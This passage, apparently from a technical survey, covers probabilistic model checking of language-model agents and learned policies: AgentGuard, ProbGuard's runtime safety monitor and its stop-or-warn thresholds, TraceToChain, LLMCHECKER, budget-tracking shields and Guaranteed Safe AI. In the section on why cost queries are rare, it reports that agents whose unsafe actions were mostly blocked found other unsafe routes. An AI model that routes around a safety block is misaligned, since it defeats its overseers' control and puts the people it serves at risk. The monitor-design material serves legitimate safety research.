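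Gross ran two language models three times each on three tasks, with at most 14,551 states. All 18 first versions reached the best possible probability, which is 0.822 for crossing the frozen lake and 1 for the other two tasks. A harder requirement concerned a taxi with a tank of 10 units that has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

```
P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]
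```

All six runs ended with a network that meets the requirement. In one run, the language model first repaired its network using a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent, but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1. All states have equal weight in the percentage, including those the taxi never visits, while a single wrong decision on its route is enough to violate the requirement.

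Neither study uses a cost operator. The fuel level is a variable of the model, like the counter `spent` in the `purse` module, so a limit on consumption becomes a condition on states. The tasks have reward functions, but these are used only for training.

### Fitting a Markov model to logs

No MDP is known for a software agent that repairs bugs, but its developers can estimate a model from logs by counting how often one kind of situation follows another.

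*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) checks an agent while it runs. The program observes each tool call, updates an MDP from the observed frequencies, translates it into PRISM's language and runs Storm to check a list of properties. The example is RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. Storm computes the maximum probability of a successful fix, the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix, and the minimum expected number of cycles until it finishes. The last is a reachability reward with a cost of 1 per cycle. Koohestani suggests treating a very high expected number of cycles as a sign of a loop and stopping the agent when the number exceeds the budget.

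The minimum is a poor detector of loops, however, because on an MDP it describes the best policy instead of the agent's own. In the running example with the free action "wait", an agent that waits nine times out of ten and otherwise chooses "careful" needs 12.75 steps on average, but the minimum over all policies is 1.5. Measuring the agent itself requires keeping the frequencies of its choices and checking the resulting chain. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no measurements of how accurate its values are. Its developers also have to define the states by hand. TriCEGAR, a 2026 mechanism by Koohestani and four co-authors, instead learns the Markov abstraction from traces.

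Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, fit a DTMC before deployment and use it as an alarm. They describe a situation by a few yes-or-no conditions, for example whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The transition probabilities come from 30 recorded runs per task, with one extra count for every transition that is physically possible. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the value of

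```
P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]
```

for the current state. If this probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In simulated household tasks with a language-model agent, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
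| stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents almost all harm because it stops most of the work. The warning keeps four fifths of the completed tasks and removes about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so a driver could not have relied on it.

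All their queries are probabilities, and they track time in the state instead. For the rule that a car must stop within 100 control cycles of a yellow light, they add a countdown with 103 states, one for "no obligation", 101 for the remaining cycles and one for a violation. A ledger for money uses the same construction.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats the logs of language-model agents as reliability data. Its program, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", adds the final states "success" and "failure", and estimates a DTMC. The results are again probabilities, mainly that of success within d steps, written `P=? [ F<=d "success" ]` in PRISM's notation. The program computes this with a matrix formula and uses neither PRISM nor Storm. Unusually, the work also tests whether a Markov chain suits the data.

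### Checking generated text and linked models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the whole text so far as the state and uses these probabilities for the transitions. The Markov property holds because the state contains all the text that the next token depends on. The number of states makes checking difficult. Even with 15 candidates per step, there are 15⁵, or about 760,000, possible continuations of five tokens.

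Their program LLMCHECKER therefore follows the most likely tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability, and sends all the others to a single state. For the opening "The player won because", with a share of 80 per cent, at most 15 candidates per step and five tokens in total, Storm computed a probability of 0.0365 that a version of Mistral continues with text that leans male, and 0.0030 that it continues with text that leans female. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build. Another query measured how closely two versions of Google's Gemma continue the opening words of *Lolita*. The probability of a near match with the original after five tokens was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.33 for the larger one.

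These figures are lower bounds on the true probabilities, provided that the leftover state does not count as the event. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, about a third, and less when 15 candidates do not reach 80 per cent. The rest belongs to unexamined texts. When Gross and colleagues raised the cut-off from 9 candidates to 32,000 for two tokens, the result rose from 0.004 to 0.005. The difference could be much larger for longer texts. The queries contain no cost operators, although the state includes a running score for gender, sentiment or similarity to a known text.

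Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) use cost operators freely in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*. They treat a system as several small models of different types, in which one model's result becomes another model's parameter. For example, they model a robot that helps people to dress with a CTMC for picking up the garment within 90 seconds, DTMCs for a pair of image classifiers that judge whether the person is comfortable, and a POMDP for the dressing itself. They represent the neural networks only by their measured error rates, so if a classifier recognises discomfort 90 per cent of the time, the model has a transition with probability 0.9. They estimate other parameters from logs, using averages or Bayesian estimation.

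Two models can also depend on each other. A motion sensor detects movement more reliably in good light, and the lighting system decides how bright to be partly from the sensor's output. Calinescu and colleagues take the share of time in low light from the lighting model:

```
R{"low"}=? [ C<=3600 ] / 3600
```

The probability of detection comes from the sensor model, and both relations are written as equations and solved together. The final queries include expected power use and, for a fleet of robots, the expected number of failures and the expected cost until the mission ends.

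### Why cost queries are rare

| Study | Model | Expected-cost query | Running quantity in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, memoryless policies | chain of a policy in a known MDP | no | fuel, capital |
| Gross | chain of a policy in a known MDP | no | fuel, jobs done |
| Koohestani | MDP from logs | cycles to completion | none in the example |
| Wang and colleagues | DTMC from logs | no | elapsed time, countdown |
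| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | DTMC from logs | no | none |
| Gross and colleagues, generated text | tree of texts | no | score of the text |
| Calinescu and colleagues | several linked models | power, failures, cost | varies by model |

Only two of the seven studies use the R operator, and only one of those concerns a language-model agent. One reason is probably that safety requirements are usually about an event, such as a collision or an empty tank. Another is that an agent has to see its fuel or capital to act sensibly, so the quantity is already in the state and a P formula can refer to it. But an agent often doesn't track token counts, money spent on tools or human reviews, and the agent's operator would most naturally enter these as reward structures.

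The wider literature on language-model agents is also mostly about events and their order. Dantas and colleagues found that temporal logic dominates the specification literature and that model checking is the most common algorithm. But none of the 38 studies in their survey gives a formally grounded guarantee for whole tasks, and runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In a single study of agents that handle customer transactions, blocking 94 per cent of the unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

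### When the fitted chain is not Markov

A fitted chain gives the right answers only if the next state depends on the current state alone. This assumption easily fails, as in the stove example from Wang and colleagues. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and one of the three conditions that define the states is whether ten minutes have passed. A robot that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the monitor assigns them the same risk. The countdown in the driving rules avoids this problem but adds a hundred states.

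Hidden differences between tasks have a similar effect. Suppose that in the running example, half of the tasks are easy and always succeed on the first attempt. The other half are hard, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.25. An attempt still costs 1 and a repair 3. Tasks in the logs take 2.5 attempts on average, so the fitted chain gives every attempt a success probability of 1/2.5 = 0.4.

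| Quantity | True value | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| expected cost of a task | 7 | 7 |
| probability of a cost of at most 1 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| probability of a cost above 21 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| probability of a cost above 77 | 0.0016 | 0.00004 |
| expected further cost when back in "work" after a failure | 13 | 7 |

The mean is exactly right. If the probabilities are plain relative frequencies from completed runs, the chain's expected number of visits to each state equals the average in the logs, so its expected cost equals the average logged cost. This holds however badly the Markov assumption fails. `R=? [ F "done" ]` from the initial state therefore only returns an average that could be computed directly from the logs. The model also provides budget probabilities and the expected cost from later states, which a runtime monitor needs, but the fitted chain's values for these are wrong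 by factors of 2 to 40.

The first reply to this objection is to test for memory. TraceToChain compares the fitted chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states, and keeps the simpler chain unless the other fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. In the example, the test would compare the success rate of first attempts (62.5 per cent) with that of later attempts (25 per cent). A chain that separates first from later attempts reproduces every true value in the table. This separation would not be enough if easy tasks could also fail, because each further failure would make it more likely that the task is hard.

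TraceToChain also compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. In simulations, this comparison alone rejected none of 15 data sets from a process with a two-step memory, while the test for memory rejected all 15. Together, the two tests accepted all 30 data sets from a true Markov chain. On unseen runs from data imitating seven agent designs, the predicted probability of success within d steps was off by at most 0.053. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that all these data came from simulated Markov chains, so the results show that the program recovers a chain where one exists. It is not yet known whether the logs of real agents pass the tests, and with few runs a test can pass because there is too little data to detect the memory.

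The second reply is to compute confidence intervals. If 15 of 30 recorded attempts with "quick" succeeded, a 95 per cent interval for the success probability runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, which puts the expected cost between 3.0 and 9.1. An interval MDP can carry such ranges through a whole model. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for their household models, and between 185 and 1,016 for their driving models under a weaker guarantee. They used 30 runs to see whether the monitor would be useful with little data. They point out that their bounds do not cover a wrong choice of states. An error of 0.1 in the probability of a loss of 500 also shifts the expected cost by 50.

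Rare losses make estimates of expected cost especially unreliable. Suppose that 30 logged tasks contain 75 attempts and no accident, and that an accident would end the task and cost 500. The raw counts give an accident probability of 0 and an expected cost of 7. Adding one count for each possible outcome raises the accident probability to 1/78 per attempt and 1/32 per task. The expected cost rises to about 22, most of it from accidents. The 30 tasks are compatible with any accident rate from 0 to about 0.095 per task, so accidents could contribute from 0 to about 47 to the expected cost.

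A new version of the language model, a different prompt or an extra tool can also alter every transition probability of an agent. AgentGuard updates its model continuously, but frequencies over the whole history adapt slowly. If an action succeeded in 800 of 1,000 attempts and its success rate then falls to 0.5, the estimate after another 100 attempts is still 0.77. Counting only the last 100 attempts adapts faster, but leaves an error of about 0.1 in either direction. A monitor's warnings can also change the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fit their chain to runs without warnings and do not update it, so it does not describe how the agent behaves after a warning.

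### Learning under a budget

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes constantly, so a check of one policy is soon out of date. A shield is a program between the learner and its environment that blocks actions that would break a requirement, whatever the learner has learned so far. The shield's guarantee depends on the quantity it tracks.

Suppose the agent must finish at a cost of at most 11 with probability at least 0.9. By the values in the section on budgets, it can begin with "quick" and still reach 0.9. If that attempt fails, 7 of the budget is left after the repair, and the best possible probability is 0.8. A shield that required 0.9 at every decision would then block every action, even though beginning with "quick" was allowed. The shield therefore has to track the tolerated risk as part of the state. The tolerance starts at 0.1. Half of the runs succeed on the first attempt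 and use none of it, so the other half can use 0.2, which is exactly what "careful" requires.

The same bookkeeping works for an expected cost. With an allowance of 5.3, a quick attempt uses 1 and leaves an average of 4.3. The successful half needs nothing more, so the failed half may spend 8.6, of which the repair takes 3. The agent returns to "work" with an allowance of 5.6:

| Guarantee | At the start | After a failed quick attempt and its repair |
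|---|---|---|
| expected cost at most 5.3 | allowance 5.3 | allowance 5.6 |
| cost at most 11 with probability at least 0.9 | 11 left, risk 0.1 | 7 left, risk 0.2 |
| no run costs more than 11 | 11 left | 7 left |

Under the first guarantee, the agent's allowance grows after it loses money. This is correct for an average, because runs that succeed immediately cost far less than 5.3, but an operator who expects a budget to shrink as the agent spends it may not want this behavior.

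ProSh, a 2025 shielding method, gives the first kind of guarantee, a bound on expected cost. It adds a risk budget to the state of a constrained MDP and uses a learned estimate of future cost to adjust the policy's choices. Its theorem also covers training, but the bound depends on how accurate the learned estimate is. Probabilistic shields that a model checker computes in advance give a guarantee about a probability, and they need the transition probabilities of the part of the environment that matters for safety. Tomashevskiy divides the budget into per-step shares, aiming for the third guarantee, a cap on the cost of every run.

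Under a hard cap, the agent has to hold back money for a possible repair, which lowers its best probability of finishing within 11 from 0.96 to 0.9. But enforcing the cap requires no probabilities, only an upper limit on what each action and its unavoidable consequences can cost. The cap therefore still holds if the fitted chain is wrong or the agent changes. The other two guarantees depend on estimates that can be wrong in the ways described above.

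### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes building safety arguments for AI from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proposal does not depend on any one formalism, but if the world model is an MDP, the specification can be a P or R formula and the verifier can be a model checker that issues certificates.

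In Gross's small taxi example, the PRISM text is the world model and the formula about the fuel reserve is the specification. Storm checks the network, so nobody has to trust the language model it comes from. The world model is the hardest part to scale up. Gross's largest has 16,496 states and is handwritten. One way to describe a larger system is to link several small models and estimate their parameters from data, as Calinescu and colleagues do, but errors in the estimates then pass from one model to the next.

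The specification can also be too narrow. Gross took the six networks that complete two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on a three-job version of the task. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Storm's result for two jobs was correct for all six, but the formula did not cover what the taxi does after the second passenger gets out.
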